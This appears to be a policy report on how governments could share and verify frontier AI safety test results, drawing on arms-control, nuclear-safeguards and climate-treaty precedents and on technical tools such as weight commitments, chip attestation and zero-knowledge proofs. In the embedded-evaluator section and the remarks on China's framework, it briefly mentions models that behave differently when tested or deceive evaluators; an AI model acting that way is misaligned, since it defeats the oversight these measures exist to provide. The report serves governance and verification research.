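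China has no single body like CAISI. Belfield, who proposed the international AI agency, wrote in 2024 that China had committed to creating a counterpart to CAISI. Two years later, the work was still divided among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and others, according to Lee and Hedlin. These agencies have broad authority over companies, but some lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models.

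A foreign government that wanted a Chinese test result would thus need both an agency with the power to get access and an institute able to run the test. Lee and Hedlin suggest that the Cyberspace Administration set the requirements while technical bodies design and check the tests. They also point to a framework from the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release green models fully, must release yellow ones in stages or with restricted access, and must hold back red ones until a review is complete. Two countries could share a model's colour without sharing the test questions, but they would first have to agree on what makes a model red.

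### An evaluator inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing an independent evaluator inside AI companies. The China technology analyst Poe Zhao described the idea in an interview with The Indian Express. The evaluator would have the same access as an employee while the company developed a model, including continuing access to training. It would test whether the model had crossed agreed danger thresholds, and crossing one would trigger a checkpoint.

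Such an evaluator could see much more than an institute that gets a finished model a few weeks before release. It could examine earlier versions, compare the model with and without safeguards, and study systems the company used only internally. It could also notice whether the model behaved differently in tests than in ordinary work.

Zhao doesn't say who the evaluator would report to, but its value to other countries largely depends on this. If it reported only to the company's management, foreign governments would learn nothing unless the company chose to tell them. If it reported to the US government, those governments would depend on American officials to pass the findings on. The evaluator would be far more useful to them if it could tell several governments at once when a model crossed a threshold and whether the company had stopped training.

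A foreign government would also want to know who hired the evaluator and who could dismiss it. For company audits in general, Lee and Hedlin recommend that an industry body or a government agency choose and pay the auditors. The same rule would suit an embedded evaluator, because a company that pays its own evaluator can replace one that causes trouble.

Britain or Japan might accept these arrangements, especially if they could send their own staff to join the evaluator's team, but China probably would not. Amodei's essay combines the proposal with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China, and Zhao expects Beijing to consider the competitive effects as well as the safety benefits. China also has no equivalent to offer in return, because its rules do not give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a company. Its AI Safety Governance Framework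 3.0 does recommend that developers check safety during training, and it lists models that deceive evaluators as a risk, so China and the United States share that concern.

### Conditions for mutual recognition

The World Internet Conference has called for major economies to accept one another's test results, which would need rules about which results count. Product testing offers a model. Under an agreement signed in 1998, the EU and the US accept tests of telecoms equipment by approved laboratories in each other's territory, and each laboratory tests against the importing country's rules. Similarly, a British institute could run a test in Japanese that met Japan's requirements, and Japan could accept the result without adopting British standards.

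The two countries would first need a shared protocol. In 2026 the network finished its first joint guidance, which covers choosing tests, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best and keeping logs. The guidance is a useful start, but it does not oblige any member to accept another's results. A binding protocol would also have to specify the model version, the state of the safeguards, the tools, the time allowed and the scoring method. Testers could register these choices beforehand, as participants in the 2024 trial suggested, which would make it harder to run several versions of a test and report only the most convenient one.

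The protocol should also state how close two results must be to count as the same. The fraud and leak tests used 156 tasks in each language. If we treat those tasks as a random sample and a model behaves safely in 46% of them, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points. Reducing it to three points would take about 1,060 tasks. Without an agreed margin, governments could argue over differences due to chance.

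Blind retesting of a sample would reveal careless or dishonest work. Suppose an institute files 50 results a year, and five of them are seriously wrong. If a foreign partner picks ten at random after the institute has filed them, it has about a 69% chance of picking at least one bad result. With 20 retests, the chance rises to 93%. The retesters should not know the original scores, since people tend to find what they expect. In the second joint exercise, reviewers could see the AI judge's ratings while making their own. The organisers of the third exercise kept the two sets of ratings separate.

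Countries should accept foreign test results only from accredited testers, and accreditation should require testers to run tests themselves. A government's name on a joint report doesn't prove that its institute could repeat the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined every member's documented role in the three joint exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models, but there was no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. Kenya's staff wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, and Singapore ran them.

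This condition could shut out poorer countries, even though they may know about dangers that others miss. AI judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a test run entirely by outsiders is least reliable where they have the least local knowledge. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and letting each lead at least one part of an exercise. Richer members could also pay for shared computing, so Kenya could retest a result that affected its own users.

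Finally, the institutes need a way to settle disputes. The 2024 trial offers a good procedure: exchange code and logs, read the transcripts together, find the cause and run the test again. That was easy with school maths, but the transcripts of a bioweapons test could contain dangerous instructions, so a few security-cleared experts might have to read them at the institute that ran the test. Cryptographic or hardware proof could help show which model produced a result, but not whether the testers had tried hard enough. Until the institutes settle a dispute, governments should act on the more worrying result, because the other may only reflect a weaker test.

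Countries could start by recognising only findings of danger. If one institute showed that a model could disable a hospital's network, its partners would warn their hospitals at once without repeating the test. They would still do their own tests before accepting that a model was safe. This would save less work than full recognition, but a mistake would usually lead to an unnecessary precaution rather than a disaster.

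### Testers who need the developer's permission

The main objection to relying on foreign tests is that testers depend on developers, who decide who may examine a closed model and how closely. Adan and colleagues cite research on how the risk of losing access or facing legal threats for probing a model puts pressure on evaluators, even without open censorship. They argue that independent testers need the freedom to choose their methods and publish their findings, the means to run and repeat tests, and enough stability to continue over time. Even a well-funded tester could lack that freedom, and none of the 12 companies in SaferAI's study promised to let evaluators report without interference.

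The evidence does not show that government institutes have softened their findings to keep developers happy. But when the British and American institutes reported weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters, their findings helped the companies. A finding that delayed a valuable release by three months would test the relationship much more, and if a tester decided not to pursue such a finding, outsiders might never hear about it.

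The objection is weakest for open models, because nobody needs permission to test them. It is also fairly weak for findings of danger, since a tester who wanted to please a developer would have no reason to invent a danger. It is strongest when an institute reports that a closed model is safe. Other governments should then ask what access the institute had, whether the developer could edit the report, and whether the developer refused any of the institute's requests.

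Legal powers to demand access would make testing less dependent on companies' goodwill, and one large market's powers could help several countries. If an American company stopped cooperating with the British institute, the European Commission could still demand access to any model the company offered in the EU. Britain could then use the European test results, provided it had already agreed with the EU on how to protect confidential information.

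## Why is verified disclosure between rivals rare, and what have treaties achieved?

Britain could rely on European test results because neither side expects the other to use them in a war. The United States and China can't assume that about each other. The information a rival needs to be sure a country is keeping its word may also reveal the country's weaknesses, and governments have often preferred to leave the rival in doubt.

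Few rivals agree to limit their weapons, even though an arms race is expensive for both sides and both would gain from stopping it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections are the main obstacle. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

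For an agreement to work, monitoring must detect cheating often enough that cheating is not worthwhile, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack, or to build weapons suited to the weaknesses it has found. An inspector who visits an army base to look for banned missiles also sees the gates, the guards and whatever else the army keeps there.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could secretly try to build a new weapon while the other monitors it. Cheating is not worthwhile if

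*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given round, and *τ* is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt. *S* is the total value the two states save by avoiding a conflict, *G* is how much better off the cheat is with the weapon than after getting caught, *k* is the cost of trying, and *δ* is the weight each state puts on the next round. The left side is the reward the cheat would lose, multiplied by the chance that the other state finds out. Even a successful attempt comes to light, because the cheat then uses its new weapon to demand more.

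Suppose the two states share something worth 1 in each round and value each round at 90% of the one before, so all rounds together are worth 10. A conflict would leave the monitoring state with 5 and the other with 3, and destroy the remaining 2. The new weapon would give the cheating state 8. Trying to build it uses up 0.1 and succeeds 30% of the time. If inspections reveal only cheating, a 56% chance of detection is enough to prevent it.

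Now suppose inspections also reveal military secrets, in proportion to their detection rate, and that these secrets help the monitoring state in a conflict as much as they hurt the other. If perfect inspections would shift 0.5 from one state to the other, any detection rate above about 63% makes a deal possible. If they would shift 2, preventing secret cheating would require a detection rate of about 99%, but above about 31%, no division of the benefits would satisfy both states, because the monitoring state could gain too much by attacking. No detection rate meets both requirements, so the states go on arming.

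In the model, by contrast, states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed no secrets, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspectors could watch everything. Distrust alone therefore does not rule out an agreement. States can also avoid the trade-off when satellites and spies already show them enough that they don't need inspectors.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm that it had suspended them, inspectors would have needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces,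 the same office protected him, and the US was helping his opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had also infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

Iraq mostly obstructed visits to those sites. Senior American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and the US invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without the trade-off. This is hard to establish because American leaders had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone. The case still shows that refusing to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating.

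Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. The naval treaties had no inspections and didn't need them, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. Air forces were harder to monitor, since a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspectors could have told the difference, as they had in Germany after 1918, but Britain would not let them in because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The head of the British navy worried about the effect of disclosure even on a friendly country, because inspectors would expose the "bareness of the cupboard" and France would then doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

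During the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but reached an agreement in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) a few years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better spy satellites, which made it possible to count missiles in fixed silos.

Satellites could not track the mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, so the treaty needed inspectors. In the early 1980s, the US proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would let Soviet inspectors into the most secret American factories. From 1986 the US asked for access to only one missile factory, with a sensor at the exit to identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. The sensor mattered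 because the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

The INF negotiations are the most encouraging of these cases for AI, because the negotiators eased the trade-off by redesigning the inspections. They could do this because they knew what distinguished one missile from another. Nobody has found an equally simple sign that a training run is producing a dangerous model.

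Coe and Vaynman calculate that the three arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure shows how important the cases are, but it doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that arms control is lacking today for a different reason, which is that the great powers do not seem to want a deal. Inspections become a problem only once governments want one. During the Cold War, leaders negotiated only after the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them. If a government seems eager for a deal, its rival may also demand political concessions in return.

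The two explanations are compatible. British records from the 1930s show officials rejecting inspections for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give. But Weisiger's account fits the recent history of AI better, because the US and China resumed talks only after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both. If he is right, a safer method of inspection will achieve little until leaders are worried enough to use it.

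### Where AI data centres fit

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare weapons technologies on two scales, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies their work to AI. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military use from civilian use. If they can't tell from a distance, inspectors have to come closer. The second is how widely the technology is used throughout the armed forces and the economy. The wider its use, the more unrelated secrets inspectors will come across.

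| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely mixed is it? | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in the 1970s | Easily | A few uses | Limits that satellites could check |
| Nuclear material | With difficulty | A few uses | Civilian use under close inspection |
| Warships between the wars | Easily | Many uses | Limits without inspections |
| Anti-satellite weapons from the 1970s | With difficulty | Many uses | Nothing, after three attempts |
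| AI data centres | They can see the building but not its work | Many uses | No limits or inspections so far |

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies and found that five had the worst combination, in which military use is hard to identify and the technology is widespread. Only one of the five, biotechnology, had led to an arms control agreement, and states have no formal way to verify it. Five is a small sample, and Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves. They also count the biological agreement as support for their theory because its verification is so weak, which makes the theory rather hard to refute.

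They explain the success of the missile talks differently from Coe and Vaynman. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and similar launch pads. By the end of the decade, the missiles were in underground silos, so American analysts could distinguish them from space rockets without needing much better satellites. If this is right, governments could make AI easier to monitor by changing how they build their data centres. A country that kept military computing in separate buildings could open its commercial sites to inspectors at less risk, although its rival would then worry about the closed ones.

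Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the worst category for arms control and consider the obstacles to controlling military AI insurmountable. They were thinking of inspections that would have to examine algorithms. Data centres are easier to observe because their thousands of chips need power and cooling. Daley therefore places them somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to see, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons.

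A duty to declare every large training run, whatever its purpose, would remove part of the first difficulty, because monitors would have to tell large runs from small ones but not military runs from civilian ones. The second difficulty would remain, because the same cluster of chips may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency on the same day.

### Daley's agreement on training runs

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, describes an agreement of this kind to find out where it would fail. The US and China would each have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computing on specified chips, and let the other side monitor it. The agreement would not cap the size of any run, so it is closer to a transparency measure than to a limit.

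National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical body run by both countries would receive a narrow set of those records and compare them with lists of chips. If it found a discrepancy, it could ask for supervised access to a site. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

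Daley assumes that both countries want early warning more than secrecy, which is plausible if neither expects a short lead to last. A country that expects a lead to bring lasting dominance would have no reason to join.

Even if both countries want the agreement, Daley expects a feedback loop. Fear of spying leads each country to restrict what monitors may see. Each is then less sure that the other is complying, and domestic opponents use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. For example, if China reported only the total use of its chips each month, American officials could not rule out a large training run split between several sites, so senators who disliked the agreement would call it unverifiable. The US might then ask for daily records from each building, but those would show how often Chinese laboratories run experiments and how reliable their chips are,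 so China would want to report less.

Better technology does not necessarily solve this problem. Software that finds hidden training runs can also extract more secrets from the same records, perhaps years later. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman's study of new monitoring tools, argues that more effective monitoring can make agreements less likely. Tools that work from outside a country's borders help because they need no consent and add no new risk, but those that work inside it help only if its government can be sure what they collect.

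Daley illustrates the loop's political side with the 1963 test-ban talks. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, and the US wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. Opponents of a ban also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern, though nobody knew how practical this was. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

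Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that monitors should be able to separate proof of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory did roughly this for one question. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists the questions for AI as where the chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether reported test results are authentic. Each question would need its own technical answer.

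He admits this is unproven. Recent research has measured and reduced leakage in six narrow tasks, but whether monitoring of frontier computing could keep secrets from a hostile government "remains conjecture". A filter also cannot stop a rival from combining even a minimal report with satellite pictures, electricity use and job advertisements to work out much of what the report left out.

The argument for the loop rests on history, since no government has negotiated an agreement like Daley's. The INF talks suggest that the loop can also run in reverse, because the side that wanted more access asked for less after learning the drawbacks of such access at home. Daley thinks joint technical work could prepare for such a compromise. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system. AI is developing too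 quickly for two decades of testing, so he proposes short exercises, which could begin unofficially, to measure what each method detects and what information it reveals.

### Biological weapons: declarations that nobody verifies

Three existing agreements give some idea of what reporting between states can achieve.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Nuclear safeguards | Paris Agreement on climate change |
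|---|---|---|---|
| What states report | Relevant facilities and activities, every year | Nuclear material and facilities, and in many states related activities too | Emissions and progress towards targets they set themselves, every two years |
| Who checks | Nobody | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Expert reviewers |
| Participation | 113 declarations in 2024, from almost 190 members | 191 states with agreements in force in mid-2025 | Nearly every country, but no longer the US |
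| Result | Somewhat more openness, but no basis for judging compliance | Assurance about all nuclear material in 75 states for 2024 | Comparable figures, with no ruling on whether a target is good enough |

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons (United Nations, 2025). In 1986 the members agreed to send each other annual declarations to reduce doubts and suspicions. The number of members sending them has risen slowly, from 106 in 2023 to 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). About two in five members still do not send them.

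The declarations contain too little detail to show whether a country is obeying the convention. Delegates accept this, and CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) records them describing the declarations as a way to build trust, not to assess compliance. They still disagree about whether members are obliged to file. The UN office that collects the declarations publishes only those that the submitting countries agree to make public, according to its *CBM Report Submissions* page. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists further problems, including doubts about accuracy. It also lists a lack of analysis, which means a government can file for years without being asked about its declarations.

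Unverified declarations can conceal major violations. The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, then ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. Its declarations in the late 1980s omitted the programme, which Russia admitted to only in 1992.

Attempts to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have gone badly. Negotiations on a binding protocol stopped in 2001. A working group has been trying again since 2023, but it works by consensus, so one country can block the rest. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the treaty's members could not agree on a programme of work, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). In August 2026, the working group's chair announced that members had agreed on 90.6% of the text of its final report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session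 of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But the session ended with only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group's last planned session is due to start on 7 December 2026.

The declarations do have some value, because preparing one makes ministries that rarely speak to each other find out what laboratories their country has. The Hiroshima questionnaire similarly improved communication inside companies. Some members fail to submit declarations mainly because they lack staff. Bhutan told the working group in 2025 that the main obstacle was resources, not politics. A small country with no frontier developer would probably say the same about a long AI questionnaire, so an AI disclosure scheme should let it file a very short one.

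### Nuclear safeguards: correct but incomplete

Nuclear safeguards go much further. Countries declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check that none of it goes into weapons. Until the early 1990s, the inspectors concentrated on what countries had declared. This was not enough in Iraq, which belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections but came very close to building a bomb before the Gulf War. A delegate at the IAEA's 1991 conference said Iraq had clearly pursued a military programme over a considerable period.

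After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its weapons programs in full. Iraq's first two declarations left out much of its work on enriching uranium. Iraq disclosed that work only in July 1991, after inspectors had used overhead images to find an army barracks and Iraq had obstructed their inspection.

A declaration can therefore be correct without being complete. A government could likewise give an accurate account of ten AI data centres and not mention an eleventh. Inspectors who visited all ten would learn a lot about them but nothing about any undeclared computing.

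The IAEA's governing board concluded that the agency already had the right to check that countries' declarations were complete. But its tools were limited, according to an agency document reproduced by the Acronym Institute. In 1997 the board approved a model additional protocol. According to the IAEA, a country that accepts the protocol declares all aspects of its nuclear fuel activities and gives inspectors wider access. Each country decides whether to accept it. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force (IAEA, 2025).

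Inspectors still find it hard to establish that a state has declared all its nuclear material. The IAEA reported that 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in 2024. It concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for another 61 it could conclude this only about declared material. An AI agreement should not promise certainty in its first years, since the IAEA could reach its full conclusion for only 75 states even with decades of experience, trained inspectors and material that can be measured.

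Inspections also depend on continued cooperation. After military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors returned to many of the undamaged facilities by November, but the IAEA (2025) said that restoring full inspections would take more work. The IAEA's head later said that he could not give assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful, and pointed to a stockpile of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

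In 2019, Coe and Vaynman used Iran as an example of the trade-off, suggesting that the 2015 nuclear deal excluded military bases because inspections there could have given the US targets for an attack. China and the US would have a similar reason to keep monitors out of data centres serving their armed forces, and the attacks of 2025 have made that fear harder to dismiss.

### The Paris Agreement: national targets in a common form

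The 2015 Paris Agreement is the closest precedent for transparency between countries with different rules. Each government sets its own climate target and chooses its own policies, so one can tax carbon while another subsidises wind farms. All report their emissions and progress in common tables, with some flexibility for developing countries. Experts review the reports, and other governments can ask questions about them.

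Reviewers under the Paris Agreement can point out that a figure is missing or a method is wrong, but they are not allowed to judge whether a country's target is ambitious enough. The agreement also sets no penalty for missing a target. These concessions helped to bring in nearly every country, but the United States still left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Many other members missed the end-of-2024 deadline for the first reports in the current format.

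Coe and Vaynman's theory helps to explain why so many governments accepted emissions reporting under the Paris Agreement. Data on emissions from power stations, cars and cattle are of little military use, and outsiders can estimate much of them from fuel sales and satellite measurements. Data on AI capabilities would be far more sensitive and far harder to check from outside. The agreement is therefore good evidence that countries with different policies can share a reporting format, but weak evidence that rivals would report honestly when the information mattered to their security.

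### Did reporting change what states did?

The effect of reporting is hard to separate from the reasons countries agreed to report. Governments with nothing to hide are the most willing to report, so a treaty can receive excellent reports from countries that would have behaved well anyway.

There is little sign that the biological declarations have changed behaviour, beyond improving coordination between ministries. CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit for biological weapons not spreading as widely as many had feared. But the ban deserves more of that credit than the declarations, which two in five members don't file.

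Current projections of future emissions are lower than those made in 2015, and many governments have strengthened their targets. Cheaper solar panels and batteries would have caused some of that improvement without any reports. But the Paris Agreement also requires countries to set new targets every five years, so in addition to the reports, voters and other governments have a regular chance to ask for more.

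The history of nuclear agreements provides the best evidence that disclosure changed behaviour, including the behaviour of countries that received the information. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspections would let the Soviet Union steal industrial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe found that the officials also thought inspections would make a Soviet attack less likely, by letting the Soviet government confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb. The inspections exposed few other military secrets, because nuclear plants are mostly separate from the rest of the armed forces.

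Finding a violation didn't always stop it. In 1992, the IAEA's samples contradicted what North Korea had declared about its plutonium, but North Korea went on to test a bomb in 2006. The experience did improve the safeguards rules for other countries. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, training material from the American laboratory PNNL, traces the IAEA's additional protocol to events in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea.

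A clean inspection record did not always reassure rival governments. By December 1998, no key questions about nuclear disarmament in Iraq remained open, according to an IAEA account carried by the Acronym Institute. But inspectors still lacked documents on weapons design and had no proof that Iraq had permanently given up nuclear weapons. After four years without full inspections, the US chose to assume the worst. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty if monitors found no undeclared training runs for several years and then lost access.

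### A format from Paris, with a few nuclear checks

The Paris format is probably the best starting point for states with different AI rules because it does not require any of them to change their laws, although no single treaty's record fits their situation. The EU could keep its AI Act, China its registration system and the US its mix of state laws and voluntary measures. Every six months, each government would fill in the same short table with its own danger threshold, the number of models its developers had trained above an agreed size, and how many of those had crossed the threshold.

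The biological declarations show that such a table is useful only if someone is assigned to read it, compare it with other evidence and ask questions, and if governments must answer within a fixed time. The table should also not need a consensus of 190 countries for every change. A small group, likely including the EU, Japan, South Korea and the UK, could start it and let others join later.

For the US and China, the table alone would be of little use, since each would suspect the other of leaving out its most important models. They would need something like the nuclear check for completeness, but only at the largest computing sites and only to find out whether anyone had carried out a large training run that the government did not declare. Monitors with such a narrow task would be likely to learn fewer secrets. Neither country has offered to admit monitors, and Trump's objection to "globalist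 regulation" makes a worldwide agency unlikely for now. A bilateral arrangement that left each country's rules alone would be easier to reconcile with that objection, though it would still have to overcome the fear of spying.

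## How could a foreign government check what it is told?

A foreign government can currently check very little of what it learns about another country's frontier models. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims that 12 developers had made about their models in 16 public documents, and found that an outsider could confirm only 21% of them using only what the developer had released with the claim. The others failed mostly because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described its procedure, or outsiders lacked access to something they needed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also found that none of the existing regimes it examined had an independent technical way to confirm that developers had accurately reported the computing used for training, or had reported every relevant run.

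Verification means checking a claim by means that do not rest on trusting whoever made it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four aims:

1. Declared models, and the outputs they produce, came about as the developer claims.
2. Those models have the properties the developer reports, such as a particular test score.
3. The owners of known data centres have accounted for all the computing done there.
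4. Nobody has a large hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips.

Checks on models and test results cover declared computing, meaning AI computing that its owner has reported. The other checks look for undeclared computing. A government needs both, because an owner can report some of its computing accurately and leave out the rest.

Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of AI chips for months, so their scheme would not apply to universities and small companies. They also assume that the state under inspection is determined to hide a violation. Their working paper, which had not yet gone through formal peer review, draws on 18 expert interviews and earlier research.

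### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Three use hardware and three rely on people.

| Layer | What it can establish | What the verifier has to trust | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | What each chip ran, in the most detail | The chip's designer and manufacturer, and the secrecy of the keys inside it | Some versions are common, but they may not withstand a state; insecure chips may need replacing |
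| Network taps, which copy data passing between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | The tap and the machines that analyse its data | Could fit existing chips; the strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared work adds up to the site's total computing | The sensors, and estimates of how much power each task should use | Could fit existing chips; technical problems remain |
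| Whistleblower programmes | Violations of any kind that staff know about | That somebody who knows will come forward | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in the official account | That staff cannot all lie convincingly | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Violations of any kind | The agency that collected the evidence | In use for other agreements; hard for third parties to check |

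The layers are useful together because each can fail for a different reason. If three methods each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one detects it is 88%. The advantage shrinks if the methods share a weakness, as when a network tap and a power meter come from the same dishonest supplier.

Verification hardware can also give someone too much power, since a chip that reports what it is running might let an outsider switch it off. Baker and colleagues therefore advise caution about tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve that use. China would probably insist on this requirement if the chips were American.

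### Did the developer make the model it describes?

Suppose a foreign developer reports that its new model scored below the danger threshold on a test of cyberattack skills. Before anyone can check the score, the developer has to identify the model in a way it cannot change later.

Before a test, the developer can send the foreign government a cryptographic commitment to the model, so that the developer can't later substitute another model without anyone noticing. The commitment is a short string of characters, produced by a standard calculation on the file containing the model's weights, and it works like a fingerprint. Changing even one weight would produce a different string, and nobody can practically reconstruct the weights from it.

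The fingerprint doesn't show how the developer trained the model. For that, the developer could also commit to a training record containing the code, the data and copies of the model saved along the way. A verifier would pick parts of the training at random, rerun them on separate computers and check whether each part produces the next saved copy.

Checking a random sample of a training run takes much less computing than repeating the whole run. Suppose a run of 5 × 10^26 operations has a record with 100,000 equal segments, of which 1% are false. A verifier who repeats 300 randomly chosen segments has a 95% chance of picking at least one false one. That means repeating 1.5 × 10^24 operations, which 1,000 chips could do in about six weeks if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Sampling is good at detecting a largely invented record, but it is poor at detecting a small lie.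 If only ten of the 100,000 segments were false, the same 300 checks would have a 3% chance of finding one.

Both governments would have to trust the separate computers to give correct answers and not leak the developer's secrets. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such mutually trusted infrastructure a tall order. The same computation can also give slightly different results on different runs, so the two sides would have to agree on how close a match must be. Researchers also still need better tests for detecting fake records that look right.

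Experiments on checking training are still very small. *SciCheck* (2026) tested its method on three kinds of neural network, with about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). One party trained on the full training set and the checking party on 30% as many examples. In some runs the researchers corrupted part of the training data, for instance by reversing the labels. This is a sensible start, but a model with 500 billion parameters would be a million times larger than the largest one tested.

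A record is also more convincing if the developer did not produce it alone. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that uses network taps to capture a cluster's traffic for later checking. The developer could not alter the record of a run after learning which parts the verifier wanted to see. The device, which is so far a schematic design, would provide raw evidence for checking declared models and accounting for known sites, but could not reveal a site without one.

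### Did the model score below the threshold?

The developer does not want to give its weights to a foreign government, and the government may not want to give its test questions to the developer. A protected computing environment, which is a sealed area of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved, could let them run the test without either seeing the other's secrets. Nvidia's AI chips have a version called Confidential Computing.

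The developer would load the encrypted weights, and the government would load the encrypted questions. The approved code would check the weights against the fingerprint, run the test and delete everything except the agreed result, which could be as brief as "below the threshold".

The hardware would then produce an attestation, a signed statement giving the fingerprints of the model, questions and code it used, along with the result. The chip would sign the statement with a private key stored inside the chip, and the government would check the signature with the matching public key. If anyone altered the result afterwards, the signature would no longer match.

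All of this depends on the chip being trustworthy. Someone who extracted its private key could sign a false result, and a hidden flaw in its design could expose the weights. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this layer. The US and Chinese governments would each have reason to doubt an attestation from a chip designed in the other country. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that open hardware designs and mathematical proofs about the software could give both sides more confidence. Someone would still have to confirm that the physical chip matched the open design, and how to do that is still a research problem.

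Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of protected testing to be available soon, but warned that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Such a weakness would matter for an agreement between the US and China, but might not matter much for one between Britain and Japan.

Cryptography can reduce reliance on the chip. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), an auditor sees the model's architecture, the test sequences, a commitment to the weights and a claimed score. The developer supplies a proof that the committed weights produce that score. The auditor doesn't have to repeat the computation and learns nothing else about the weights.

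This is a much stronger guarantee than a signature from a chip that might be compromised, but it suits only some tests. The test sequences are public in this design, which rules out questions that would help someone build a weapon. The score also has to come from a fixed formula, such as a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. A test in which an AI agent spends hours using many other programs to break into a simulated power station would be far harder to express this way.

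Neither method shows that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, so a genuine result can still come from a weak test.

### Is the tested model the one people use?

A signed result is useful to other countries only if the developer releases the same model it tested. *Silent Updates* (2026) looked at nine AI providers and found that public documentation and ordinary access to their services were generally not enough to confirm this. A government could have a genuine test result for one model while its hospitals were using another.

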